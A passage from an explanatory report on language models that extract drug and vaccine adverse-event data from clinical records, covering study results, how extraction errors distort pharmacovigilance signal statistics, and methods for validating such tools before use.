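Fei and colleagues used constrained generation to have models extract the date, drug, duration, total quantity, daily quantity and number of refills from records of medicines for opioid addiction. Their reference standard covered 10,369 prescriptions for 776 patients at five US clinics, each with its own record format. The researchers dropped models with fewer than one billion parameters because they struggled to produce reliable structured output in early tests.

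They reported two figures for each of the other models. Coverage is the share of prescriptions for which they could match the model's output to the reference by clinic, patient, date and drug name. Accuracy is the share of those matched records in which every value was right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all prescriptions that the model got entirely right.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy when matched | Entirely right, of all records |
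|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87% |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.1% | 92.2% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.0% | 91.1% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.6% | 90.9% | 69% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | 85.2% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.5% | 78.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.0% | 91.0% | 49% |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.3% | 68.1% | 23% |

Qwen3 4B scores almost as high as the best models on accuracy, but that score can leave out mistakes. If a model gets a date or drug name wrong, its record may fail to match, which lowers coverage instead of accuracy.

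Results also varied widely between clinics. Qwen3 4B covered 97% of the prescriptions at one clinic and 2% at another. A good score on one institution's records is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another's, even when the fields are the same.

Some errors involved quantities. The models read "250 g" as 250 tablets or films a day, and they often failed to convert monthly injections into a daily quantity. The researchers added checks on units and plausible ranges, and set the duration of injections by hand. Most of the input was already in labeled fields, such as "quantity: 84 tablet", so extracting data from a patient's narrative would probably be harder.

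### Llama 2 and GPT-4 on endoscopy reports

*Deep sight* (Wiest, Ferber and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a local model could replace GPT-4 for finding complications in German colonoscopy reports. The models had to decide whether perforation, aspiration (inhaling fluid into the lungs) or bleeding that needed treatment had occurred. The prompt included three invented examples. The researchers refined it on 171 reports, then tested the models on 501 others against the consensus answers of three medical experts.

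| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82% | 79% |
| Llama 2 70B, German fine-tuning ("Sauerkraut") | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, German fine-tuning ("EM German") | 74% | 98% |
| Llama 2 13B, German fine-tuning ("EM German") | 72% | 97% |

The Sauerkraut version came close to GPT-4. The two EM German versions produced fewer false positives but missed more than a quarter of the complications, so German adaptations of the same model can make different kinds of error. A keyword search had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 85%.

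These models are old, and answering three yes-or-no questions is much easier than filling in a full VAERS record. The study is still good evidence that a hospital could do this narrow task in 2024 without sending reports to an outside company.

### BioDEX and whole case reports

*BioDEX* (D'Oosterlinck, Remy and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark for extracting the many fields a safety report needs. It matches about 65,000 published articles with 256,000 reports that safety staff submitted to the FDA based on those articles. The full reports include doses, dates, the outcome of each reaction, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug, but the benchmark task covers only seriousness, sex, drugs and reactions.

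On the test articles, FLAN-T5-Large, a small open-weight model that the researchers fine-tuned, had an F1 of 59.1%. GPT-4, prompted with seven examples, had 53.1%. As an estimate of human performance, the researchers compared different reports based on the same article, which gave 72.0%. They consider this a lower bound. The scores for each field, on a separate validation set, show where the difficulty lies:

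| Field | FLAN-T5-Large, F1 | GPT-4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| Sex | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Drugs | 61.8% | 51.0% |
| Reactions | 34.1% | 12.6% |

The models did badly on reactions, the part that matters most for safety monitoring, but the overall score doesn't show this. Scoring required an exact match, so a reasonable synonym counted as an error. GPT-4 also received only part of each article, but roughly doubling the amount of text didn't raise its overall score. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the fine-tuned model did better because it had learned the reports' terminology from thousands of examples.

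Later work has moved toward searching for terms. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) describes a method by D'Oosterlinck and others in which a model suggests terms before the usual search and ranking steps. *Kalypso* (2026) uses a similar sequence on BioDEX and has a model check only the doubtful matches against the article. It uses BioDEX as a workload for software that runs language models, so it is not a new test of the full report task.

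### Whole records from hospital notes

Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on a task closer to adverse-event reporting, using Chinese hospital notes. For each note, the model returned the relevant sentence, the drugs and the reactions. Each prompt included the five most similar cases from a collection of annotated notes.

F1 was 0.96 when a note counted as correct if at least one drug or reaction overlapped with the reference. It was 0.70 when the sentence, drugs and reactions all had to match exactly, and the model got 55% of the notes with adverse events completely right. When the model found the right sentence, its most common error was leaving out reactions. It also sometimes returned "nausea and vomiting" as one reaction instead of two.

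About half of the notes in that test contained an adverse event, compared with only 4.6% in a second test on unselected notes. In the second test, precision on the lenient measure fell from 0.98 to 0.72, while recall stayed at 0.94. That is about 17 false alarms per 1,000 notes. In the main test, all three models in the study got the same 15 notes wrong. In 12 of them, the models reported an adverse drug event that the annotators had not marked. Some of these notes described real harm with another cause, such as itching after a plasma transfusion. Others described only a precaution, such as stopping a drug to prevent kidney damage.

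### Missing information

A model can guess when a narrative doesn't give a fact. Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on Polish children's records. The prompt told the models to return "None" for anything unavailable. In one output, the model wrote that the text did not give the patient's sex, then entered female "based on the common gender for a 13-year-old".

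People can also add guesses after the model has finished. About 20% of the prescriptions at one clinic in Fei and colleagues' study lacked key quantities, so the researchers filled in typical values for the same drug. That is reasonable for estimating how long a group of patients had medication, but in a safety report it would put a guessed dose on an individual's record.

Dates are especially difficult. The Kentucky system had to determine which of five conditions each of 100 patients had ever had, and the earliest date of each. For spinal cord injury, the most common of the five, F1 was 0.85 for whether it had occurred and 0.67 for its date. Across all five conditions, 39 of the 104 dates the model returned agreed with the experts' dates, even though only the year had to match. Some of the mismatches may be the experts' errors, and some notes gave vague dates such as "about a decade ago".

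Models also leave out facts that the narrative gives. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used a language model to compare 3,600 extractions by 12 models with the original patient narratives. Extractions in valid JSON kept about 75% of the facts on average, and only 1.9% of the extractions kept them all. Commonly lost facts included exposure details and negative findings. In a vaccine report, the exposure is the vaccination, so its date and product should be required fields.

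### Reworded prompts and repeated runs

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested how much the wording of a prompt matters. He wrote three prompts for the same schema and ran them on hospital discharge summaries with two closed models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. The models could answer 17 of the items, such as whether the patient had shock, with yes, no or "not documented". He set the temperature to zero to rule out random sampling as the cause of differences in the output.

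The median agreement between prompts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. About 69% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" and "not documented", kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one.

Treating denied and unmentioned events the same does little harm in a list of adverse events, because neither "no fever" nor a report that doesn't mention fever adds an event. But a recovery field needs to distinguish "still not better" from no mention of recovery, and a prompt should define both.

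When the task was to choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories, switching between the large and small models with the same prompt changed the choice for nearly half of the notes, while rewording the large model's prompt changed it for about one in eight. An institution that can keep its model fixed avoids the model-related changes, but has to retest when it upgrades.

Fewer studies have tested repeated runs of the same model and prompt. Wiest and colleagues ran their test set five times and found no significant differences in the results. However, the classification of individual reports can change between runs even when the totals are similar. If two runs each misclassified 42 of 501 reports, they could agree on every report or differ on as many as 84. The AskGLP1 study found that repeated runs can also choose different MedDRA terms.

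Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences on graphics processors can still change an answer. Running the same few hundred narratives several times and counting the fields that change would directly measure repeatability.

### Other languages

Much of a model's training text is in English. For Llama 2, Wiest and colleagues cite about 90% English and 0.17% German, which may explain why German fine-tuning helped. Translating reports into English first is an alternative, but it can remove information. In Polish, "pacjent" is a male patient and "pacjentka" a female one, but Tworek and colleagues' translations used "patient" for both. Llama 3's average accuracy on sex fell from 98% to 94%. Its score for drug names rose from 0.86 to 0.89, probably because Polish changes the endings of drug names and English doesn't.

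Local writing habits caused larger errors than the language itself. Polish doctors wrote a child's age as "5 4/12", meaning five years and four months. Gemma extracted the exact age correctly from 81% of one doctor's records and 16% of another's. A simple rule-based program was right more than 95% of the time for every doctor. A rule-based program may therefore be better than a model for fields with a predictable format.

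Mouheb and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did about as well on original Dutch brain-scan reports as on its own English translations. The exception was "splinter infarcts", a local term for small, thin areas of damage, which the model often translated as "small infarct". Balanced accuracy for that field fell from 66% to 37% with translation, and an instruction to translate the term literally raised it to 65%.

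## What do extraction errors do to safety monitoring?

Analysts count how often each event is reported with each product and look for pairs that appear more often than expected. They rarely act on a single coded report. Extraction errors affect monitoring by changing these counts, and an error rate that is harmless for one event can completely hide another.

### How analysts look for signals

VAERS can't show how often an event follows a vaccine, so analysts compare reports with other reports, an approach known as disproportionality analysis. It starts from four counts:

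| | Reports with the event | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine of interest | a | b |
| All other vaccines | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of the vaccine's reports that include the event by the same share for all other vaccines:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Suppose 20 of 2,000 reports for one vaccine include an event (1%), compared with 100 of 50,000 reports for the others (0.2%). The PRR is 5. Chi-squared, which measures how far the four counts are from what chance alone would produce, is about 53. A common rule counts a pair as a signal if the PRR is above 2 and chi-squared is above 4. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events* applied this rule to an HIV medicine. Many analysts also require at least three reports.

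A high PRR based on only two or three reports can easily be due to chance. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by pulling the result toward "no association" when counts are small. One Bayesian measure, the information component, is the base-2 logarithm of observed reports divided by expected reports. In the example, the expected number of reports would be 2,000 × 120/52,000 = 4.6 if the event and the vaccine were unrelated. The 20 observed reports give log₂(20/4.6), or about 2.1, before the adjustment for small counts.

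Signal detection methods make many mistakes even without a language model, and extraction errors add to them. In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, the information component, on 69 drugs in the FDA's database for medicines. Of 2,337 effects later added to US product labels, it flagged half before the label changed. Only 16% of its alerts were correct by the same standard.

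### The same signal with different errors

The table shows how extraction errors change the example.

| Extraction error | Vaccine of interest (of 2,000) | Other vaccines (of 50,000) | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Misses 40% of true events everywhere | 12 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Misses 40% for the vaccine of interest only | 12 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Misses 40% for the other vaccines only | 20 | 60 | 8.3 |
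| Adds the event to 0.5% of all reports | 30 | 350 | 2.1 |
| Adds the event to 1% of all reports | 40 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Misses 40% and adds 0.5%, everywhere | 22 | 310 | 1.8 |

A 40% miss rate is realistic, since AE-GPT missed 37% of the adverse events outside the nervous system. If a tool misses the event at the same rate for every vaccine, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) stays at 5, but the smaller count widens its 95% interval from 3.1–8.1 to 2.7–9.3. Missed reports could also delay a signal early in a vaccine's use, because a tool that misses two of the first four leaves the analyst with fewer than the three needed.

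If the misses affect only the vaccine of interest, the PRR falls to 3. If the tool missed 60% of that vaccine's events, the PRR would be exactly 2 and the vaccine-event pair would no longer count as a signal.

When an event is rare, even a low false-positive rate can weaken a safety signal. Suppose a tool finds all 120 reports that truly include the event, but also wrongly adds the event to one in 200 of the other reports. Its specificity is 99.5%, but across 52,000 reports it adds about 260 false cases. Its precision is therefore only 32%, and the PRR falls to 2.1.

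The reason is that false positives add about the same amount to both shares, which pushes their ratio toward 1. If p is the true share of reports with the event, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

share after extraction = r × p + f × (1 − p)

The second term hardly matters when p is much larger than f, but it dominates when p is smaller than f. If the event in the example were ten times rarer, with the same true PRR of 5, a 0.5% false-positive rate would reduce the measured PRR to about 1.15. For rare events, a low false-positive rate therefore matters at least as much as high recall.

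The errors in the last row of the table are the hardest to notice in practice. The tool returns 22 reports of the event for the vaccine of interest, but about ten are false, and the signal has disappeared. Because 22 is close to the true count of 20, checking the total would not reveal the problem.

Uneven false positives can also create a false signal. Suppose the event appears in 0.2% of reports for every vaccine, so the true proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 1. If the vaccine of interest has 2,000 reports, four of them mention the event. If the tool wrongly adds the event to 0.5% of that vaccine's reports and to none for other vaccines, the four become 14 and the PRR rises to 3.5. A model would make this error if it recorded numbness after flu shots as Guillain-Barré syndrome.

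Errors can differ between vaccines. One model in the prescription test by Fei and colleagues did well at one clinic and failed at another, probably because the clinics kept their records differently. Manufacturers also write reports in their own styles, so a model that misreads one company's style will make more errors on that company's vaccine. Changing the coding method can also distort comparisons between vaccines. If a model codes reports on a new vaccine while the older reports keep the terms that people chose, the PRR partly reflects differences between the model's coding and people's coding. Running the same tool over the older reports makes the comparison fairer.

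Some researchers calculate the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) from counts of events instead of reports, and then even correct extractions can shift it. Suppose coders recorded five events per report for every vaccine, and a new tool finds seven per report for the vaccine of interest. If 20 of that vaccine's 2,000 reports mention the event being monitored, those 20 are now a share of 14,000 events instead of 10,000. The PRR falls from 5 to 3.6, even though the tool made no mistakes about that event.

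### One condition under several Preferred Terms

MedDRA's detail also weakens signals. Schroll and colleagues concluded that the dictionary had made coding more specific but signal detection much more difficult. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* (Buchanan and Li, 2023) gives the example of abdominal pain, which MedDRA splits into Abdominal pain, Abdominal pain upper and Abdominal pain lower. A low potassium level can be coded as Hypokalaemia or Blood potassium decreased, which are in different System Organ Classes.

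Scattering reports of one condition evenly across several Preferred Terms (PTs) mainly lowers the count for each term. If six reports split evenly over three PTs, each has two, which is below the usual minimum of three for signal detection.

Uneven scattering across terms distorts the ratio itself, and it is common. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* (Freppel, Benis and colleagues, 2026) examined how reports to the World Health Organization's database described lung inflammation and scarring from five drugs. The PT Interstitial lung disease made up less than 40% of the terms used for this group of conditions. It was the main term in reports from France and Japan, while Pneumonitis was more frequent in reports from the United States and Germany. Among reports on the cancer drug nivolumab from people who weren't health professionals, 63% used the term Pneumonitis.

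Suppose the 20 and 100 reports in the example are all cases of this lung condition, and the vaccine of interest is in use mainly where coders prefer Pneumonitis:

| Search | Vaccine of interest (of 2,000) | Other vaccines (of 50,000) | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonitis | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 4 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Either term | 20 | 100 | 5 |

A search for one term finds no signal and a search for the other finds one four times too strong, although every code is defensible. A language model that consistently preferred one of the two terms would produce the same pattern if it coded only the newer reports. Freppel and colleagues warn that a tool trained on existing databases could copy or even amplify such coding habits.

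Analysts can search for either term with a Standardised MedDRA Query (SMQ), a published list of terms for one medical condition. *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses* compares SMQs, which typically hold 50 to 200 terms, to a net for retrieving cases. The SMQ for interstitial lung disease has 47 narrow terms, which fit the condition closely, and 36 broad terms, which may or may not indicate it. Analysts count each report once, even if it includes several of the terms.

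An SMQ makes many coding disagreements harmless, because a near-synonym is usually on the same list. It can't recover an event the extraction step missed, and it keeps any event the model invented. It also brings in unrelated conditions. If a broad list picks these up in 0.5% of all reports, the PRR in the example falls from 5 to 2.1, as it did with false positives. Buchanan and Li prefer the FDA's more targeted lists. The one for anxiety also covers nervousness and panic attacks.

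MedDRA's own higher levels are a poor substitute for purpose-built lists. According to *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, a search for abdominal pain needs PTs from at least two High Level Terms, which also contain Breath odour and Hiccups. Haguinet and colleagues tested the next level up by letting each PT draw on evidence from its High Level Group Term. This raised the share of known effects flagged in time from 50.1% to 55.6% but lowered precision. For meningitis, the group also contained pneumonia and the common cold, which diluted the signal.

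The paper's own method weights other terms by how close they are in meaning, wherever they sit in the hierarchy. It flagged 57.0% of the effects, on average about five months earlier than the single-term method. For one drug, it detected mouth ulcers about two and a half years earlier. However, precision fell from 16.1% to 14.5%. Earlier detection is the best argument for grouping terms, since the overall balance of hits and false alarms was slightly worse.

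Building the lists automatically is still unreliable. Vandenhende, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map*, compared their company's embedding-based tool with 104 FDA lists. The tool's best average F1 was 0.39. At its best setting for abdominal pain, it found 13 of the FDA's 58 terms. A looser setting recovered 95% of the FDA's terms on average, but only 3% of the terms it returned were on the lists, so a person would have to do most of the selection.

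### Has anyone measured the effect on real signals?

No published study appears to have coded a set of VAERS reports with a language model and compared the resulting signals with those from human coding. The closest test is *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* (Kelly, Stanford and colleagues, 2026), which used topic modeling, an older technique for grouping words that tend to occur together. The researchers counted a report as describing pain if at least 5% of its text belonged to the pain topic.

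One study used a program to identify pain in Australian reports on pelvic mesh, an implant that the regulator withdrew for one of its main uses in November 2017 after serious complications. Compared with clinicians' readings, the program found all 70 pelvic-mesh reports of pain but also flagged seven of the 32 without pain. For other kinds of mesh, it missed a few true cases and flagged somewhat fewer false ones. Using the program's classifications, all three statistical methods in the study detected a signal for pain in the second half of 2014, about three years before the withdrawal.

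The researchers then simulated 1,000 versions of the data with plausible classification errors. Every method still detected the signal in every version, but not always on the same date as in the original data. The signal came earlier in 29% of simulations with the PRR and in 42% with the information component. It came later in 17% with a method designed for repeated testing. When the researchers shuffled the device labels so that no real difference existed, the PRR gave a false signal in 4.9% of simulations and the other methods did so in fewer.

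That is reassuring only for common events. The clinicians found pain in 70 of the 102 pelvic-mesh reports, so a 22% false-positive rate could do little harm. In the vaccine example, where 1% of reports include the event, the same rate would reduce the PRR from 5 to 1.03.

### What better extraction can't fix

Even a perfect tool can extract only what people report. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, voluntary incident reporting captures 5–10% of adverse drug events. If people report 10% of cases and a model misses 40% of those, the database contains 6% of all cases. Perfect extraction would raise that to 10%. Under-reporting also distorts the PRR in the same way as missed extractions. The effect is small if under-reporting is even across vaccines, but large if, for example, news coverage prompts reports about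 only one of them.

A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) doesn't mean a high risk. Suppose doctors give a million doses of each of two vaccines, and each vaccine has 20 reports of fainting. The first has 2,000 total reports, and the second has 10,000 because it causes more sore arms. Compared with the second vaccine, the first has a PRR of 5 for fainting, although both have the same number of fainting reports per dose.

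The comparison group can also hide a real problem, which statisticians call masking. Suppose a database has 45,000 reports on each of two similar vaccines and 10,000 on all others. The event appears in 1% of reports for each similar vaccine and in 0.2% for the rest. Comparing one similar vaccine with all other vaccines gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of only 1.2, because the second similar vaccine makes up most of the comparison group. Excluding that second vaccine from the comparison group gives a PRR of 5.

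Masking is central to a current dispute about COVID-19 vaccines. In April 2026, Wiseman (2026), in *Wiseman Testimony*, told a US Senate committee that VAERS procedures required CDC to use the PRR while the FDA used empirical Bayes, a method that also shrinks results based on few reports. In September, the *BMJ* published an investigation of how the agencies had used these methods. Fung (2026), in *When statistical models fail*, summarizes its finding that CDC's leaders relied only on empirical Bayes, which produced no signals while the PRR produced many. He considers both methods inadequate because empirical Bayes misses too much and the PRR raises too many false alarms.

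*Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026) quotes the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris, who attributes the missing signals to masking, because reports on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines dominated the database. She adds that in 2021 other analyses of VAERS and other monitoring systems still identified myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, as a rare effect. Both methods used the same reports, so more accurate coding would not have settled the dispute.

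### Can models judge whether a vaccine or drug was the cause?

Some researchers have gone beyond extraction and had models assess causation in individual reports. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and smaller versions of each on 337 pairs of a drug and an adverse event. The models sorted each pair into standard categories, including "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". The reference answer was the majority opinion of three experts.

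Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 depending on the model and prompt. The most accurate combination matched the experts on 80% of pairs, but a program that always answered "unlikely" would have matched them on 61%. The model correctly identified 91% of the "unlikely" pairs but only 28% of the "possible" ones, which it usually moved to a neighboring category. The researchers recommend such models for sorting cases, not for independent decisions. They built the cases from structured database fields, so the scores don't include errors from reading a narrative.

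In Abate and colleagues' VAERS study of heart inflammation, which used older models, GPT-3.5 reached the same conclusion as a human expert in 71% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 53%. But GPT-3.5 followed the World Health Organization's sequence of questions correctly in only 34% of cases and Gemini in 7%, so they reached many of the matching conclusions through faulty steps.

Judging whether a vaccine caused an event depends partly on whether a causal link between them is already known. For myocarditis, a model can answer this from its training text. For a new reaction, nothing in that text would support a link, so a model might well rate the case as unrelated. An extraction tool that dropped events rated unrelated before counting would remove the unexpected effects that VAERS exists to find, while keeping the known ones.

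## How can an extraction tool be checked before use?

An institution can check an extraction tool by testing it on a sample of its own reports, then running it beside the existing process without acting on its output. Published scores cannot replace these tests. In Spaanderman and colleagues' comparison of open-weight models, the choice of model and prompting method left 45–80% of the variation in scores unexplained, depending on the task. Most of the 83 studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed were retrospective, benchmark-based or proof-of-concept, so they provide little evidence of how a tool performs in daily work.

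The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) describes the general steps for checking a tool in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from a working group that included regulators, drug companies and academics.

### State the job and the cost of each error

A tool can be tested only against a description of its task that specifies which reports it will receive, which fields it has to return and what happens to those fields next. "Extract adverse events" is too vague. A usable description might read, "For English-language reports on any vaccine, from patients or clinicians, list every event after vaccination with the reporter's words, a current Lowest Level Term and an onset date. A coder reads the narrative and checks the record before it enters the database."

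Which errors matter depends on what happens after the tool runs. A coder who reads every narrative can add an event that the tool missed. If the tool only sorts reports so that coders read possible anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) first, they will read a missed case later. If nobody reads the narrative, the event is lost.

An office can then decide how many false events are as bad as one missed event. Suppose a tool has two settings. In 1,000 reports, the strict setting misses 10 events and adds 50 false ones, while the generous setting misses 5 and adds 200. The generous setting misses 5 fewer events but adds 150 more false ones, so it is better only if one missed event is worse than 30 false ones. That is hardly true of a sore arm, but it may be true of anaphylaxis if a coder can reject a false case in a minute.

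The harm from errors also depends on whether the output goes into a clinical record or a monitoring database. If a patient's chart wrongly lists anaphylaxis after a flu shot, clinicians may withhold the vaccine for years. Zitu and colleagues recommend that software always send its alerts to a clinician and never change a patient's medicines by itself. In a monitoring database, one false entry among thousands hardly matters, but a false-positive rate of 0.5% can hide a signal for a rare event.

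| | Clinical record | Monitoring database |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Treating one patient | Comparing counts across vaccines |
| Worst errors | A false allergy, or a missed severe reaction | False cases of a rare event, or errors that differ between vaccines |
| Cause of the event | A clinician has to judge it before the next dose | The event stays in the data whatever its cause |
| Uncertain entry | A clinician can ask the patient | The reporter's wording stays with the code for later review |

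A tool may be accurate enough for a database that compares vaccines but not for patient charts. Missing 20% of events for every vaccine might be tolerable in the database because the ratios between vaccines would stay the same, but few clinicians would accept that miss rate for severe reactions in a chart.

### Build a test set from local reports

Two qualified coders should code each test report without seeing each other's answers or the tool's output, which could sway them, and a third should resolve any differences. CIOMS prefers coders who don't know which model is under test and recommends giving them a written guideline. The guideline has to specify, for example, whether physiotherapy counts as an event.

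The two coders' original answers are worth keeping because they show how often people agree on these reports. Where several MedDRA terms fit a phrase, the third coder can list them all. CIOMS warns that counting a neighboring term as an error may be inappropriate in such cases. Reusing past codes takes less work than coding reports again, but an office should leave out any that followed outdated rules.

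A purely random sample would consist mostly of sore arms and fevers. Since 85–90% of VAERS reports describe relatively minor events, 200 random reports would include only about 20 to 30 serious ones. The office therefore has to add enough of these:

- reports in patients' own words
- long reports with many events
- deaths, hospital stays and other serious outcomes
- the rare events it most wants to detect
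- reports with no adverse event, for which the right answer is an empty list
- every language it receives
- vaccines that did not appear in the reports used to write the prompt

Including unfamiliar vaccines in the test set guards against a kind of overlap that CIOMS describes. If the development and test sets cover the same few products and the tool will later be used on others, the score will be too optimistic, even if no report appears in both sets.

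The office should score each group of reports separately, such as patients' and clinicians' reports, but small groups give imprecise results. If the tool finds 54 of 60 events in patients' reports (90%), the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 95%. With groups of that size, the office could detect only a large difference between patients' and clinicians' reports in the share of events found.

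Developers should choose the prompt, model and settings before they open the test set. If they rewrite the prompt after seeing the results, they need new reports for the final test.

### How many cases does a rare event need?

Suppose a tool misses a share m of true cases. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

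m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With no misses in 300 cases, m is about 1%, so the office can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no higher. Every miss in the test raises the number of cases needed for the same assurance:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed to show a miss rate of 10% or less | 5% or less | 1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
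| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues tested a commercial model at the drug company GSK on 89 published articles. The model correctly identified all 25 abstracts that contained an adverse event and all seven articles with pregnancy information. Those results are compatible with miss rates of up to 11% and 35%, respectively. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers wrote their prompts using the same 89 articles.

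Finding enough cases is harder than the calculation. If an event appears in 1% of reports, finding 300 cases requires about 30,000 random reports. At ten minutes each, one coder would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and double coding would take twice as long. An event that appears in 0.1% of reports would require about 300,000 reports. Offices therefore have to select likely cases deliberately, for example by searching past codes and the narratives.

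Picking test cases by keyword search can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose a database has 1,000 true cases of an event, and a keyword search finds 900 of them. If the tool detects 95% of those but only 40% of the other 100, which use unusual wording, its true recall is 89.5%. A test set built from the keyword search would give 95%. Searching in several unrelated ways reduces the problem but can't remove it, because cases that no search finds never enter the test. CIOMS refers readers to *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Noren, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) for a longer treatment.

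Precision is even more sensitive to the mix of reports. If a tool finds 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other reports, then in a test set of 300 cases and 300 other reports it makes 285 correct flags and 3 false ones, a precision of 99%. In 30,000 ordinary reports that include 300 cases, it makes 285 correct flags and 297 false ones, a precision of 49%.

Medical imaging has the same difficulty. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in patients with Barrett's esophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer. On a test set with a realistic share of positive cases, every team's precision was below 4% at the high recall the organizers required.

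Measuring precision takes much less reading than measuring recall. The office runs the tool on a large random sample, and people check only the reports it flags. In the example, they read 582 reports instead of 30,000. The same check gives the false-positive rate, but it can't show how many cases the tool missed, and the office has to repeat it when the model changes.

### Fix the thresholds before the test

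People who have already seen a score of 88% can easily persuade themselves that 85% was good enough. The office should write down its thresholds first and apply them to the unfavorable end of the interval, not to the score itself. These are illustrations for a monitoring database:

| Output | Threshold | Smallest test that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events | Miss rate of 5% or less | No misses in 59 cases |
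| A rare event under watch | False-positive rate of 0.1% or less | No false flags in about 3,000 reports without the event |
| Lot numbers | Invented values in 1% or less of reports that give none | No invented values in 299 such reports |
| Preferred Terms | No more than 3 points below a human coder | Several hundred events coded by both |

The effect on signals can guide the choice of an acceptable false-positive rate. In the earlier example, where a vaccine had a true proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the ratio to about 3.7, and a rate of 0.5% would reduce it to 2.1. Few tools may reach 0.1% for a vaguely defined event. If a tool doesn't, people have to check every flag before counting it.

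Comparing the tool with a human coder is fairer if the coder did not help build the test set and works under normal conditions. The two coders who built it helped decide its answers, so scoring them against those answers would overstate their accuracy.

After scoring the tool, someone should read its errors as well as count them. CIOMS gives the example of software that removes patients' names from documents. If it leaves in a full name after "Mr", users may stop trusting it, even if it removes nearly all the others. Leaving in "AF" is more forgivable, because it could be a patient's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

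### Tests that need no labels

The office can find some faults without reference answers by changing a narrative in a way that should have a known effect, running the tool on both versions and comparing the records. Here are some changes to the invented flu-shot narrative, which includes the phrases "on fire" (describing the patient's arm), "felt woozy", "no fever" and "had migraines for years".

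| Change to the narrative | Expected effect on the record |
|---|---|
| "Flu shot Tuesday" becomes "Got my flu jab on Tuesday" | None, apart from the quoted wording |
| "Felt woozy" becomes "didn't feel woozy" | Dizziness disappears and the arm pain stays |
| "I'm a 34-year-old woman" becomes "I'm a 71-year-old man" | Age and sex change, but the events don't |
| "Flu shot" becomes "shingles shot" | The vaccine changes, but the events don't |
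| The migraine sentence moves to the beginning | None |
| A new sentence says that the patient's sister had a seizure after her shot | None |

Changing the vaccine named in a report is especially useful for signal detection, because it shows whether the tool adds Guillain-Barré syndrome to reports of numbness only when they mention a flu shot.

Because nobody has to code the reports, an office can run these tests on thousands of narratives. It should also run the unchanged narratives twice to measure the variation between runs. If 3% of event lists change between identical runs and 8% change when the patient's sex does, about five percentage points are due to the change of sex. Some changes are legitimate, since a miscarriage can't stay in a man's record and a nasal vaccine doesn't cause injection-site pain. A person should also check a sample of any model-written paraphrases, because they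 may alter the meaning.

These tests can reveal faults but can't show that a tool is accurate. For example, a program that returned an empty event list for every report would fail only the test in the table that requires the arm pain to stay.

### Automatic checks on each record

Software can also check every record during normal use. Some checks need only the narrative and the dictionary:

- The phrase quoted as evidence occurs in the narrative.
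- The MedDRA term exists, is current and matches its code.
- Doses, lot numbers and test results in the record also appear in the text.
- The onset date is not before the vaccination or after the report.

Engineers call such checks guardrails, meaning constraints on a model's input or output. They stop many invented values, but misreadings such as the denied fever in the earlier example record can still pass. *Confident but unsupported*, a paper on using language models to assess liver injury from drugs, describes a related problem in which a response cites valid records but overstates indirect evidence.

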